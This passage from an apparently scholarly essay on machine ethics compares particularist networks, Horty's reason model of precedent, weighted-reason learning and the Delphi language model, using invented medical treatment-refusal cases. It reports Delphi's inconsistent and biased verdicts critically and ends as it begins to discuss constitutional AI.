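Guarini thought this could not be the whole of moral reasoning, because people also reclassify cases. Like Marius's mother, they notice that they have judged two similar cases differently and ask whether any difference between them justifies it. The answer is a general claim, even if a modest one, such as "it makes no difference whose son he is". Guarini concluded that principles best explain how people reclassify cases.

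A network that only classifies has no comparable step. Suppose it has learned to respect the refusal in Case 1 and override it in Cases 2 and 3. If a doctor objects that nobody in Case 3 faces a risk he hasn't accepted, the network can't consider her objection. Someone can change the label on Case 3 and retrain the network, but that person has already decided who is right, and retraining may also change verdicts on other cases that nobody is checking. Guarini argued that anyone who builds a machine that can't question what it was first taught is assuming that its designer made no mistakes.

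A designer could add a second program to search for conflicting verdicts, as GenEth does when it detects identical descriptions with opposite verdicts. But similar cases are rarely identical, so the program would need a list of the differences that might matter. Such a list would bring back at least part of what the particularist wanted to avoid.

In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), Guarini doubted that Dancy's particularism could explain why some analogies are stronger than others. He argued that if one precedent is closer to a new case than another, it must be closer in some respect. Standards such as "consent counts in favour of respecting a choice" identify those respects. They don't have to settle any case alone, but they must be short enough for a person to understand and discuss.

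### The generalist reply

Generalists, who think that moral reasoning depends on principles, can accept most of Dancy's examples. The principle about the book was badly stated. A better one is that you should return what you have borrowed to someone who had the right to lend it, which covers both versions of the story. Likewise, pleasure counts in favour of an action unless it is pleasure in another person's suffering. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argued in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that reasons can depend on context just as Dancy describes while principles specify the contexts.

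Particularists answer that the list of exceptions may never end. This objection has some force against anyone who hopes to finish the list, and GenEth's ethicist did have to keep adding features. It is weaker against a program that can accept new exceptions as cases require them, as courts have done for centuries with rules that nobody regards as complete.

Generalists can also question what Guarini's network shows. A trained network that is reset before each case always gives the same output for the same input, so its verdicts follow a pattern, however complicated. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could say that the network learned a principle that its output doesn't include. That seems right, but the doctor who disagrees about Case 3 still can't argue with a principle that exists only as thousands of connection strengths.

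Brad Hooker objected, more practically, that particularism makes people hard to rely on. It is risky to depend on a promise from someone who thinks that a promise may count for nothing in the next case. A patient deciding whether to tell the hospital about his infection has the same problem, because he needs to know beforehand how the doctors will treat his refusal. He could learn something from a network by changing one fact at a time in the description and checking whether the verdict changed. If it changed when the neighbours agreed to the risk, he would know that their agreement affected the result, but not whether it should have.

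## Formal models of precedent applied to ethics, since 2011

A patient who wants to know how the doctors will treat his refusal could also look up how they treated earlier ones, but that helps him only if earlier decisions bind later ones. In *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011), the philosopher John Horty studied how a court's decision constrains later courts that face different cases, while leaving them some freedom to respond to new circumstances. His reason model, which he developed further with Trevor Bench-Capon, defines the limits of that constraint.

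### How a decision ranks reasons

The model describes cases by factors, as some of HYPO's descendants did. A reason is a set of factors that all favour the same side, and a decision has three parts:

- the facts, which are a set of factors that may favour either side;
- the outcome;
- a rule, which names a reason, present in the facts, that supports the outcome.

According to *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022), the rule's reason contains the factors that the judge considers sufficient for the outcome, given all the factors favoring the other side. The reason need not prevail in every case.

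In Case 1, "competent choice" favours respecting the refusal and "harm to the patient" favours overriding it. The doctors respect the refusal because the choice is competent, and in doing so they rank that reason above harm to the patient. They also rank some reasons they never thought about. Suppose a decision with the facts X rests on the reason R. The decision ranks a reason V for the winning side above a reason U for the losing side if

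U ⊆ X and R ⊆ V.

The first condition requires every factor in U to have been present in the case on the losing side. The second requires V to include at least the factors that decided the case. So if a later patient has made a competent choice and kept to it for a year, those two factors together also outrank harm to the patient.

A set of precedents is inconsistent if one decision ranks reason V above reason U and another ranks U above V. The model requires a new decision to keep a consistent set consistent. The decider may choose either outcome if each can be supported by a reason that preserves consistency. A precedent forces an outcome when every available reason for the opposite outcome would make the set inconsistent.

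Ilaria Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (2022), cites Horty's shortcut for finding conflicts between decisions without checking every pair of reasons. Two decisions with opposite outcomes conflict exactly when the reason for each is also present in the facts of the other.

The model is closely related to the idea that judges narrow earlier rules within Raz's limits. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty showed that a model of precedent based on modifying rules is equivalent to one based on ranking reasons, though the two look different. He argued that ranking reasons better describes what courts do.

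### The treatment-refusal cases as precedents

The doctors want to override the refusal in Case 2, which involves competent choice, harm to the patient and harm to others. They can't give harm to the patient as their reason, because that would conflict with Case 1, where competent choice outweighed the same factor. Giving harm to others as their reason creates no conflict, because that factor was absent from Case 1.

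The model therefore permits both stipulated verdicts but restricts the reasons the doctors may give for the second. A doctor who overrides the refusal in Case 2 "for the patient's own good" contradicts Case 1, even though her verdict is acceptable. Most tests of consistency would not detect this contradiction because they compare only verdicts.

If the designer had provided only one factor, "harm", the two cases would have identical facts and opposite verdicts. GenEth reports this as a contradiction, and no wording of the reasons could prevent it.

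The reason for the decision in Case 2 also affects which later cases it binds. Suppose a carrier feels well but could infect his neighbours, and refuses treatment. If the doctors overrode the refusal in Case 2 because of harm to others, they must override his too. But if their reason was harm to the patient and harm to others together, it doesn't apply to the carrier, and they are free to decide either way. The result model, a simpler version of Horty's theory, always counts every factor that favours the outcome as part of the reason. Under this model, as *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains, a precedent binds only when every difference makes the new case at least as strong for the same outcome. The carrier's case is weaker than Case 2 because overriding his refusal would do him no good, so the result model would leave the doctors free.

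In Case 3, the people at risk have agreed. If we add "others agreed" as a factor that favours respecting the refusal, the precedents allow either outcome. The doctors may override the refusal because of harm to others, as in Case 2. They may also respect it, but their reason must include the agreement, because harm to others outweighed competent choice in Case 2.

Giving the agreement as the only reason would rank it above both kinds of harm, so the doctors would later have to respect the refusal of a badly confused patient whose neighbours had agreed to the risk. Giving "competent choice and others agreed" as the reason avoids this.

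Case 4 has the same facts as Case 1 as long as the only factors are competent choice and harm to the patient. Case 1 then forces the doctors to respect the refusal, even though the patient will die. If we add "fatal" as a factor that favours overriding, they become free. These are the results for three ways of describing the cases, assuming that the doctors gave harm to others as their reason in Case 2:

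| Factors for overriding, and any additions | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|
| harm to the patient; harm to others | must override | must respect |
| the same, plus "fatal" for overriding and "others agreed" for respecting | free | free |
| harm to the patient; harm to others who have not agreed | must respect | must respect |

If the first doctor to decide Case 3 respects the refusal because the choice is competent and the others agreed, a colleague who would have overridden it must respect the refusal in later cases like it. This gives a hospital a way to make two doctors with different beliefs treat their patients alike, which McLaren's programs could not provide. The hospital's policy can also depend on which doctor was on duty first.

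### Factors with degrees

"Fatal" is a crude way to describe severity, and it doesn't cover an illness that would blind the patient. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021) report that researchers came to regard factors as too coarse for precedents, because some aspects of a case can favour a side to different extents. Later versions of the model therefore let a case take a position on a scale, as HYPO's dimensions did. Horty (2025) devotes a chapter of *The logic of precedent* to the subject.

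The result model extends easily to scales. Suppose we rate harm to the patient from 1 to 10, where Case 1, which leaves him with a limp, is a 3 and Case 4 is a 10. If the doctors respected the refusal at 3, they must respect any refusal at 3 or below when nothing else differs. Above 3 they are free to respect or override it. If they now override the refusal in Case 4, they must override at 10, and refusals from 4 to 9 remain open. If they then respect a refusal at 6, only 7, 8 and 9 remain open. If they instead respect the refusal in Case 4, they must respect refusals at every level, because 10 is the top of the scale.

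This captures severity but weakens the precedents. A patient whose illness rates 4 is hardly worse off than the one in Case 1, yet Case 1 doesn't bind his doctors. On a finer scale, almost any two patients would differ, and almost every difference in the wrong direction would free the doctors from the precedent. Some scales also have no clear direction. For example, it is unclear whether being 80 counts for or against a patient's refusal.

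Bench-Capon and Atkinson, in *Dimensions and Precedential Constraint*, argue that putting scales into the reasons complicates them unnecessarily. They would use a scale earlier, to decide which factors a case has, and then apply precedents to plain factors. For example, a hospital could count any harm rated 7 or more as "grave harm". Case 1 would then bind the doctors at 4, and Case 4 would be open. This approach seems better suited to a machine that has to treat patients predictably, but somebody must defend the choice of 7, and patients at 6 and 7 may fare very differently.

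Factors can also depend on one another. A doctor infers competence from other facts, such as that the patient passed a formal assessment or discussed his prognosis lucidly. A model could apply precedents to those basic facts or to "competent", the intermediate factor they support. Suppose the patient in Case 1 had passed the assessment and a new patient has only discussed his prognosis lucidly. Under a model with intermediate factors, both are competent, so Case 1 binds. Under a model restricted to basic facts, the reason for Case 1 is missing, so Case 1 leaves the doctors free to decide either way.

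In *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*, Bench-Capon reports that Canavotto and Horty found such divergences in both directions. He concludes that intermediate factors should play no part in constraining outcomes, though he thinks them invaluable for explaining a decision. His view is awkward in this example because a patient could lose the protection of Case 1 merely by showing competence in a different way. But it allows for the possibility that a formal assessment is stronger evidence than a conversation.

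### Norms for a robot childminder

A machine could learn its norms from past decisions. *Normative Reasoning for AI*, a report by Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues on a 2023 seminar, includes Canavotto's summary of a project with Horty and Eric Pacuit that models machine ethics on precedent in the common law. She describes the resulting body of norms as "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances", and proposes a childcare robot as a possible application.

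Our own example shows what those three properties could mean in a household. Nina wants to climb the apple tree. Her father lets her because she climbs well, although she might fall. A few days later she wants to climb it with her small brother on her back, and her mother forbids this because he might fall. The robot now has a precedent from each parent. Neither parent wrote a general rule about trees or needed to foresee the case the other would face. If Nina asks again to climb alone, the robot must let her. If she wants to take a friend's toddler up, the robot must refuse because of the mother's decision, provided that it recorded "might hurt a smaller child" as the factor.

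If the tree is wet one day and the robot has a factor for wetness, no precedent settles the case. The robot can detect this and ask a parent, whose answer becomes a third precedent. GenEth's principles couldn't mark a case as unsettled in this way.

The robot still needs somebody to supply the factors and recognize them in the garden. It also needs to know a parent's reason, which people often don't give. If the mother says only "no", the robot could follow the result model and treat every factor that favors refusing as part of her reason. The robot would then be cautious about how much it infers from her decision, which would lead to more questions.

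Parents make perhaps a few dozen such decisions a week, but a car needs far more norms. The AXAIS project, led by Ciabattoni, Horty and the AI researcher Mateis, aims to automatically translate large collections of norms, such as traffic regulations, into a form that AI systems can use, according to the Vienna science fund WWTF. It also aims to derive complex norms from simple decisions.

### When the precedents already conflict

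The original constraint assumes that the existing precedents are consistent, which Canavotto calls unrealistic. If they already conflict, every new decision leaves the set inconsistent, so the constraint would forbid any decision. She studies a repair suggested by Horty, under which a decision may not add new inconsistencies. Canavotto proves that this rule never imposes contradictory requirements. In every case it either requires one outcome or permits both.

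One of her examples concerns people who have moved abroad and want to change where they pay tax. Mr. A had a permanent job in the new country but had spent only one month there, and the court ruled for his home country because of the short stay. Mrs. B also had a permanent job and a one-month stay, as well as a bank account, and the court ruled for her because of the job. The decisions conflict because the first ranks the short stay above the job and the second does the opposite.

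Mr. C has a job in the new country, has spent one month there and still owns a house at home. The court must find for his home country, even though the two earlier cases conflict. His only argument for the new country is his job, and a short stay outweighed a job in Mr. A's case. A job outweighed a short stay in Mrs. B's case, but she didn't own a house at home, so her case doesn't show that a job outweighs a short stay and a house together.

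Canavotto states the general test using two kinds of precedent. A defeater of a proposed decision is a precedent for the other side that conflicts with that decision. A supporter is a precedent for the same side in which a reason no stronger than the proposed one prevailed against at least as many opposing factors. The court may not make a decision that has a defeater but no supporter. Checking every pair of opposing reasons would take about a million checks with 20 factors, ten for each side, while this test needs at most 150 comparisons with 50 precedents for each side.

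The rule produces an uncomfortable result for the treatment-refusal cases. Suppose a hospital recorded Cases 1 and 2 using the single factor "harm", so that its precedents conflict. If a new patient's case has only competent choice and harm, the doctors may respect his refusal or override it, because either decision repeats an old inconsistency. Suppose they have also begun to record whether an illness is fatal, and they meet Case 4. Case 2 is a defeater for respecting the refusal, and Case 1 can't support respecting it because the doctors there didn't face a fatal illness, so they must override the refusal.

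That verdict comes from Case 2, where the doctors were worried about the neighbours, but the record lists only "harm". A system that follows this rule can keep working when precedents conflict, as they probably do in any real collection. Unlike GenEth, though, it doesn't stop to check whether the conflict arose from a missing distinction.

Where the rule permits both outcomes, Canavotto suggests counting precedents. In her example, three possible decisions for one side each have one defeater and at least one supporter, while the only possible decision for the other side has two defeaters and one supporter. She concludes that any of the first three is better. She leaves open what to do when the counts are less one-sided. Counting makes sense if each precedent reflects an independent judgment, but if four doctors copied a fifth doctor's verdict, the five resulting precedents reflect only one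 independent judgment.

Courts usually resolve conflicts between precedents by considering which court decided each case and when. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) treats a decision that ignored a binding precedent from a higher court as *per incuriam* ("through lack of care"), so later courts can discard it. In an earlier model, any such violation meant that no outcome could be forced. The 2024 model also allows for courts whose decisions bind only in some situations, such as the High Court in England. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* continues this work with a formal logic for precedents from different times and jurisdictions.

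A hospital could use this approach by giving its ethics committee more authority than a doctor on the ward. The childminder's case is less clear because Nina's parents have equal authority. If the later decision always prevailed, Nina would soon learn to ask the other parent whenever one refused.

### Escaping a precedent with a new factor

Adding "fatal" freed the doctors in Case 4 from the precedent. A critic could say that this makes precedents useless, because any two cases differ somehow and a doctor who dislikes a precedent can always call one of the differences a factor. The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin similarly argued that Raz's limits on changing rules are illusory, because a judge can reword any rule that breaks the limits as an equivalent rule that doesn't.

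Suppose a doctor meets Case 1 again, except that the patient is left-handed. If left-handedness is a factor that favours overriding his refusal, she may override it and remain consistent with the first decision.

One reply is that the model applies only to facts that somebody has already accepted as relevant, and nobody should accept this one. That is correct, but it means the model can't itself exclude bad factors. The reply is more useful for machines than for judges, because a judge can propose a new factor at any time, while a designer can restrict a robot to the factors people have given it. The robot then can't invent an excuse, and anyone can read the list to see which excuses are available.

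A new factor also has to count against the earlier outcome to justify departing from a precedent. If a patient like the one in Case 1 has discussed his refusal with his family as well, the doctors can't use this to override the refusal, since it only strengthens his case. Without a new factor against the earlier outcome, they can depart from the precedent only if the new case lacks part of the reason for that outcome.

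Distinguishing a case also creates a precedent. If the doctor gives left-handedness as her whole reason, she has ranked it above competent choice. She must then override the next left-handed patient who refuses treatment for a harmless freckle, unless something other than competent choice supports his refusal. She can narrow the precedent by giving "left-handed and harm to the patient" as her reason, but she must still treat other left-handed patients like the original one the same way. This is a problem for a doctor who wants a one-off exception, but not for Hare's fanatic, who would accept applying the reason to every such patient.

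The replies show that precedents constrain a decider who shares a list of factors with everyone else and can't change it alone. Precedents don't help with a disagreement about the list. If one doctor thinks death is a factor and another thinks a competent adult's choice makes it irrelevant, the second will accuse the first of evading Case 1. Each will be right about what the model requires given their own list.

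### Reasons with weights

Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit assign numerical weights to reasons in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024), whereas the reason model only ranks them. They start from a common philosophical picture in which the reasons for and against an action are weighed on a scale. The action is required if the reasons for it are heavier and forbidden if the reasons against it are heavier. The picture leaves open what counts as a reason, so utilitarians and followers of Ross can both use it.

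Alcaraz and colleagues include three kinds of facts that matter morally without being reasons for or against anything. An undercutter reduces the weight of a reason to zero, an attenuator reduces it, and an amplifier increases it. These can also act on one another. Every consideration has a default weight, and the system calculates its final weight from whatever affects it in the case. In the simplest of the four formulas they tried, the system adds the amplifiers, subtracts the attenuators and doesn't let the result fall below zero. Another formula multiplies and divides instead. The system then adds up the reasons for each option, subtracts the reasons against it, and permits the option with the highest total, or all the tied options if there are several.

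Their example is about a piece of cake. You promised your mother that you would eat it (weight 2), and you would enjoy it (2). Your niece is hungry (3) and would enjoy it too (2), but she stole a toy today, which counts against rewarding her (3). Then you learn that she sincerely regrets the theft, which attenuates that reason by 2, and your mother releases you from your promise, which undercuts it. We calculated the totals at each stage:

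| Situation | Eat the cake | Give it to your niece | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the regret and the release | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 2 − 3 = 2 | eat it |
| your niece regrets the theft | 4 | 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 | either |
| your mother also releases you | 2 | 4 | give it to her |

All four formulas give these totals.

This structure accommodates some of Dancy's examples. In one, a book you borrowed from a friend was stolen from a library, and the theft undercuts your reason to return it to your friend. The structure has more difficulty with a factor that favours an action in one case and counts against it in another. An undercutter can remove the favourable weight of a torturer's pleasure, but making that pleasure count against the torture requires a separate negative reason.

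### Consent as a reason and as an undercutter

The mother's release resembles the neighbours' agreement in Case 3. It removes a reason to keep the cake without adding a reason to give it away. A designer could treat the neighbours' agreement the same way, as something that undercuts harm to others as a reason, or as a separate reason for respecting the refusal, as we did in the reason model.

Suppose competent choice has a weight of 3, harm to the patient 2 and harm to others 3. These weights fit Cases 1 and 2.

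| | For respecting | For overriding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 3 | 2 | respect |
| Case 2 | 3 | 2 + 3 = 5 | override |
| Case 3, agreement as a reason with weight 1 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 5 | override |
| Case 3, agreement as a reason with weight 3 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 5 | respect |
| Case 3, agreement as an undercutter | 3 | 2 + 0 = 2 | respect |

If agreement is a reason, the verdict depends on a weight that cannot be inferred from Cases 1 and 2, and a sufficiently serious infection would outweigh the agreement. If it is an undercutter, the numbers for Case 3 are the same as for Case 1, so any weights that support refusal in Case 1 also support it in Case 3, however dangerous the infection is.

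The two versions also give different results when the risk the neighbours accepted turns out not to exist. Suppose they have agreed to the risk, but the illness is not contagious and will kill the patient, which raises the harm to him from 2 to 5. Without the neighbours' agreement, overriding his refusal wins by 5 to 3. If their agreement is a reason with a weight of 3, respecting the refusal wins by 6 to 5, so the patient is left to die because they accepted a risk they never faced. If their agreement is an undercutter, it changes nothing, because there is no harm to others for it to cancel. This is a strong argument for treating consent as an undercutter, at least when it concerns a risk to the person who consents.

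This version can also handle doubtful consent. If the neighbours only half understood the danger, their agreement could attenuate the harm instead of cancelling it. If the patient paid poor lodgers to sit with him, the payment could undercut their agreement and restore the harm to its full weight, so the system would override the refusal, as in Case 2. Where only some neighbours have agreed, the designer needs a separate reason for each group, because otherwise one person's agreement would cancel the harm to everyone.

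### Estimating the weights

Alcaraz and colleagues estimate default weights from cases in which people already know the right options, using a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. The algorithm starts with ten lists of weights, all set to 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5, and scores each list by how many training cases it gets right. It is more likely to keep lists with high scores. It then makes new lists by combining parts of two existing ones, and randomly changes single weights to introduce new values. The process repeats for 100 generations.

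They tested the algorithm on artificial data. A program generated a large random network of considerations with five options and secret weights, then drew 500 cases from it. The algorithm learned from 200 of these and predicted the permitted options in the other 300. It was right about 90% of the time with 50 considerations and more than 80% of the time with 100. They also tried noisy data, where each training case had a 10% to 40% chance that its right answer was replaced by a random one. In another test, they skipped the learning and left every weight at 2.5. The table gives the share of correct predictions for each formula. In the second column, the training and test data came from the same formula.

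| Formula | No learning | Learning | Learning with 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| additive | 62.0% | 90.3% | 90.6% |
| multiplicative | 69.1% | 92.1% | 92.6% |
| first mixed formula | 72.6% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| second mixed formula | 72.5% | 94.6% | 94.2% |

The noise made almost no difference, which surprised them. They suggest that much of the accuracy comes from the structure of the cases, meaning which considerations are reasons, which are undercutters and what each one affects. The first column supports this. They credit good weights with 30 to 40 percentage points of the accuracy, but the differences between the first two columns are only 22 to 28 points.

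Alcaraz and colleagues take the result as a sign that the method can handle real data, which contain mistakes and contradictions. However, their artificial mistakes were random, so they did not all push the weights in the same direction, whereas human mistakes often do. If a hospital's doctors habitually dismiss the refusals of elderly patients, the algorithm will learn to do the same. The network was also random, so people have no moral views about it. Alcaraz and colleagues say that they have not tested the system on real-world data and that it isn't ready for use.

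The paper compares the new system mainly with GenEth, which can't learn until somebody removes the contradictions from its cases. The new system can accept them. But if a designer enters Cases 1 and 2 with one reason called "harm", no weights fit both verdicts. The genetic algorithm will then get only one of them right, and unless the designer examines the score, she may not notice which patient's case it gets wrong. GenEth also produces a principle that people can read, whereas this system produces a list of weights.

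Unlike the reason model, a system of weights doesn't distinguish cases that its precedents settle from cases they leave open. If the system treats agreement as a reason and is trained only on Cases 1 and 2, the weight of agreement never affects the score. Random changes can leave that weight anywhere between 0 and 5, so two runs of the algorithm could produce different verdicts on Case 3 after training on the same verdicts. Adding Case 3 to the training data would help determine the weight, but not whether agreement is a reason or an undercutter, because the algorithm adjusts only the weights. Alcaraz and colleagues expect experts, such as professional ethicists, to supply the structure.

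## Language models guided by verdicts, written principles or case libraries, since 2021

The programs described so far need somebody to turn each case into factors, duties or logic before they can compare it with others. A language model can take the case as a paragraph of ordinary English. This saves a great deal of work, but the designer loses the list of factors that showed which differences a program could respond to. Developers have tried to guide a model's response by training it on a large number of verdicts, giving it written principles, or letting it consult a library of decided cases.

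### What Delphi learned from

The best-known example of the first approach is Delphi, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained it to predict what people would say about everyday situations. Delphi is old and small by 2026 standards, but its developers described its data, scores and mistakes in detail, and the public sent its online demo more than four million queries.

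Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgments from existing datasets. About 1.5 million come from Social Chemistry, which includes rules of thumb such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others". In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) point out that much of the material came from Reddit, especially a forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. IFLScience denied that Delphi had learned morality from that forum. Both accounts are roughly right, because the forum supplied many of the situations, while paid crowdworkers supplied the judgments.

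Delphi labels a situation positive, negative or discretionary, and adds a short phrase such as "it's rude". It can also output agreement or disagreement with a statement such as "women cannot be scientists". The developers took a language model with 11 billion parameters, already trained to answer common-sense questions, and trained it further on the Norm Bank. They reworded many examples as questions and varied the grammar so that Delphi would not depend on one way of describing a situation.

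"Discretionary" means that the decision is up to the individual, which is close to what Mill wanted for conduct that affects only the agent. A patient's refusal in Case 1 should therefore be labelled discretionary, and his refusal in Case 2 should be labelled negative. But Delphi calls it "bad" to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy. Talat and colleagues object that this is uncomfortable or unhealthy rather than unethical. The developers included such judgments on purpose, and in a later paper they cite psychologists who see no coherent distinction between moral and conventional norms. Including these judgments makes "bad" hard to use here, because if Delphi applied it to the refusal in Case 1, a doctor couldn't tell whether it meant that the patient was being foolish or that she should stop him.

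### How accurate it was

The developers compared Delphi with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with no special training on moral judgments. In one test they gave GPT-3 thirty worked examples, and in another they gave it none. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Norm Bank examples that Delphi had not seen.

| | Delphi | GPT-3, 30 examples | GPT-3, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 92.8 | 82.8 | 60.2 |
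| Situations, three labels | 80.4 | 49.9 | 41.7 |
| Situations, positive and discretionary combined | 93.5 | 68.9 | 52.3 |
| Statements, agree or disagree | 98.0 | 82.2 | 68.1 |

Delphi's overall score is the average of two human evaluations, in which crowdworkers judged whether its phrases were plausible and a majority of three decided each one. Plausibility is a weak test of consistency. A rater might find "respect the refusal" plausible in Case 3 and "override it" equally plausible the next day, so a system could score well while giving opposite answers to two versions of the same case.

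Delphi's developers tested its response to relevant differences more directly with 259 situations, which they wrote by adding or changing context. For example, Delphi disapproves of mowing the lawn at night but accepts it "if you live in the middle of nowhere". This difference is relevant because the objection to mowing at night is that it disturbs the neighbours. Delphi got 88.7% of the situations right, against 72.6% for GPT-3 with thirty examples and 75.4% with three. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, add that when context changed people's judgment, Delphi's answer always moved in the same direction as theirs. When the size of the change also had to match, agreement fell to 74.5%.

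Delphi seems to have learned this from examples that contained context. The developers trained one smaller version on simple situations only, such as "speaking", and another on a mixture that included "speaking loudly in a library". The mixed set was a seventh the size of the simple one but produced higher accuracy, 89.7% against 87.1%. A designer who wanted Delphi to separate Case 1 from Case 2 would therefore do better to add cases that mention who is at risk than to add many plain refusals.

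The 2025 paper also reports 79.5% for GPT-4, released in 2023, and concludes that general training does not fully equip a model to predict people's moral judgments. The comparison somewhat favours Delphi, because GPT-4 received no examples while Delphi had trained on data of exactly this kind. Thirty examples had raised GPT-3's score by more than 22 points.

Delphi's results on the ETHICS benchmark suggest that accuracy on single questions can overstate a model's consistency across similar ones. Its developers gave it 100 training examples for each task before testing it. Three of the tasks group four or five questions that differ by small edits, and a model earns credit only if it answers the whole group correctly. On these tasks, Delphi scored 55.6% for justice, 49.6% for duties and 29.5% for virtues. It scored 81.0% on common-sense morality, where each question counts separately. The tasks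 differ in other ways, but group scoring alone explains much of the gap. We calculate that a system with 86% accuracy on single questions would get every question right in only about 55% of groups of four, if its errors were independent.

### The contradictions users found

Users quickly found mistakes in Delphi's answers. *Can a machine learn morality?* (2021) reported that some thought Delphi "woefully inconsistent". Delphi told a software developer that she should die to avoid burdening her friends and family. IFLScience repeated an answer that Vox had found, in which Delphi approved of genocide "if it makes everybody happy".

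The developers list more examples themselves:

- Practising the drums is okay at 12:00 and at 12:15, but rude at 12:30.
- Torturing a cat "in secret" is cruel, but doing it "if others don't see it" is okay.
- Killing a bear is wrong, and so is killing a cute bear, but Delphi changes its judgment for an ugly one.
- Performing genocide is wrong, but okay "if it creates jobs".

The drums and cat examples clearly violate Hare's requirement, since a paraphrase or a small change in time is hardly a relevant difference. The time might matter if it affected the neighbours' plans, but Delphi had no such information. The genocide example shows a different mistake. Creating jobs is a reason in favour of most things, but Delphi gave it far too much weight here. Jiang and colleagues suspect that harmless phrases which usually accompany good actions can lead the model to the wrong answer.

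Systems like Delphi often have no specific mechanism to enforce consistency. Delphi answers each description separately, without looking up earlier cases or its answers to them. If its answers to two cases are consistent, that is because training happened to produce weights that make them so.

Jiang and colleagues, who developed Delphi, also varied only the group of people in a statement. They paired 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities, producing 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everyone has all of these rights, so they counted any disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements. It made no errors for gender or sexual orientation, but it denied rights in 6.07% of the statements about economic status, such as those about poor or homeless people.

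To reduce the errors, the team selected 78,131 queries that people had sent to the demo, many of them about race, gender or other identities. At least three crowdworkers checked Delphi's answer to each one. The team then trained a new version, Delphi+, with these corrections. Its answers disagreed with 0.68% of the statements, and its accuracy on the Norm Bank hardly changed. Targeted corrections therefore work to some extent, but the developers had to know which kinds of queries to correct.

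Revisions also mean that the same question can get different answers on different days. According to IFLScience, the demo soon stopped giving approving verdicts on genocide for the sake of happiness. That change was an improvement, even though it made the verdicts less consistent over time. But the system didn't show users which other verdicts had changed, and the example about jobs suggests that correcting the verdict on one wording doesn't necessarily correct the verdicts on similar ones.

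### Whether pooled judgments form one view

Talat and colleagues thought the problem went deeper than individual mistakes. They argued that Delphi's developers collected judgments to describe what a population believes, then built a system that tells people what to do. Members of a population can be expected to disagree, but contradictory judgments are no use as guidance. Praising the diversity of the judgments would then be close to saying that an ideal ethical model should contradict itself.

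Our example shows how this can happen even when nobody makes a mistake. Three crowdworkers consider Case 3. Each thinks the doctors should respect the refusal only if two things are true: the people at risk have really agreed, and such agreement removes the objection to the risk.

| | Have they really agreed? | Does agreement remove the objection? | Respect the refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First crowdworker | yes | yes | yes |
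| Second crowdworker | yes | no | no |
| Third crowdworker | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

All three are consistent, but their majority answers aren't, because the majority accepts both conditions for respecting the refusal and then overrides it. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox because it can happen in a court with several judges. A system trained on the majority answers would learn all three answers, and adding more crowdworkers would not necessarily fix the inconsistency.

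Jiang and colleagues replied that the argument is "philosophically mistaken". They wrote that a finished moral theory must be consistent, but the judgments it starts from need not be, because methods such as reflective equilibrium exist to reconcile them. They conceded that Delphi doesn't resolve inconsistencies in exactly the way such methods require.

The reply is right about moral reasoning in general. Marius's mother and the ethicist who used GenEth each started with two verdicts that clashed, noticed the clash and did something about it. Delphi's training, however, adjusts the system to match the verdicts, including any that clash, and its output gives no sign of the clashes. So the reply shows that someone could build a consistent system from inconsistent judgments, but not that Delphi is one, and Delphi's developers don't claim that it is.

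The two sides also disagree about averaging. Talat and colleagues recall a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close. They argue that morality has no equivalent of the ox's weight, which anybody can check. They add that discriminatory views about Roma are common in much of Europe, and held by a majority in some areas, and that averaging those views wouldn't make them correct. Jiang and colleagues offer nearly the same comparison, with marbles in a jar, as an argument that a believer in objective moral truth could make for pooling judgments, though they don't endorse it. Even for such a believer, the comparison works only if people's errors mostly cancel out, which doesn't happen when many people share a prejudice.

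*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), a later version of the critique, repeats that a system which issues moral judgments cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms. Delphi's developers instead compare it to the World Values Survey, which reports what people in many countries believe without telling anyone to believe it. The comparison would be stronger if Delphi reported how people's answers divided. A survey can report that 55% of people disapprove of something, whereas Delphi outputs "it's wrong", so someone who disagrees doesn't learn that many people share her view or what the others were thinking. The developers list answers that express a spread of opinion among their questions for future work.

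Talat and colleagues care about this partly because societies change their moral views through argument. They quote Mill's remark that the universal belief of one age can become an absurdity to a later one. A patient can argue with a doctor about Case 3, and the doctor can answer for her decision. He can't argue with a crowdworker whose judgment, along with a million others, shaped the system's answer, because neither knows who the other is.

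### How written principles enter a model

A developer can make the standard easier to dispute by writing it down. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and others proposed constitutional AI, which *Case Repositories*, by Feng, Chen and colleagues, describes as reinforcement learning with feedback from an AI system, based on principles that a person provides. Roughly, a model produces two answers to a request, and a second model, or another copy of the first, picks the one that better fits one of the principles. Training then makes the first model more likely to give answers like the ones picked. Anthropic calls its document of principles a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own a model specification.

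This saves a developer from collecting a verdict for every kind of case, but the principles need interpretation. Here are two that we wrote for the treatment-refusal cases, and which come from neither company:

1. Respect a competent adult's choice when he alone bears the risk.
2. Don't let anyone impose a serious risk on other people.

The principles fit the stipulated verdicts. The first covers Case 1 and the second covers Case 2. The first also covers Case 4, so the doctors should respect the refusal even though the patient will die, unless a reader thinks that children who lose a parent also bear the risk.

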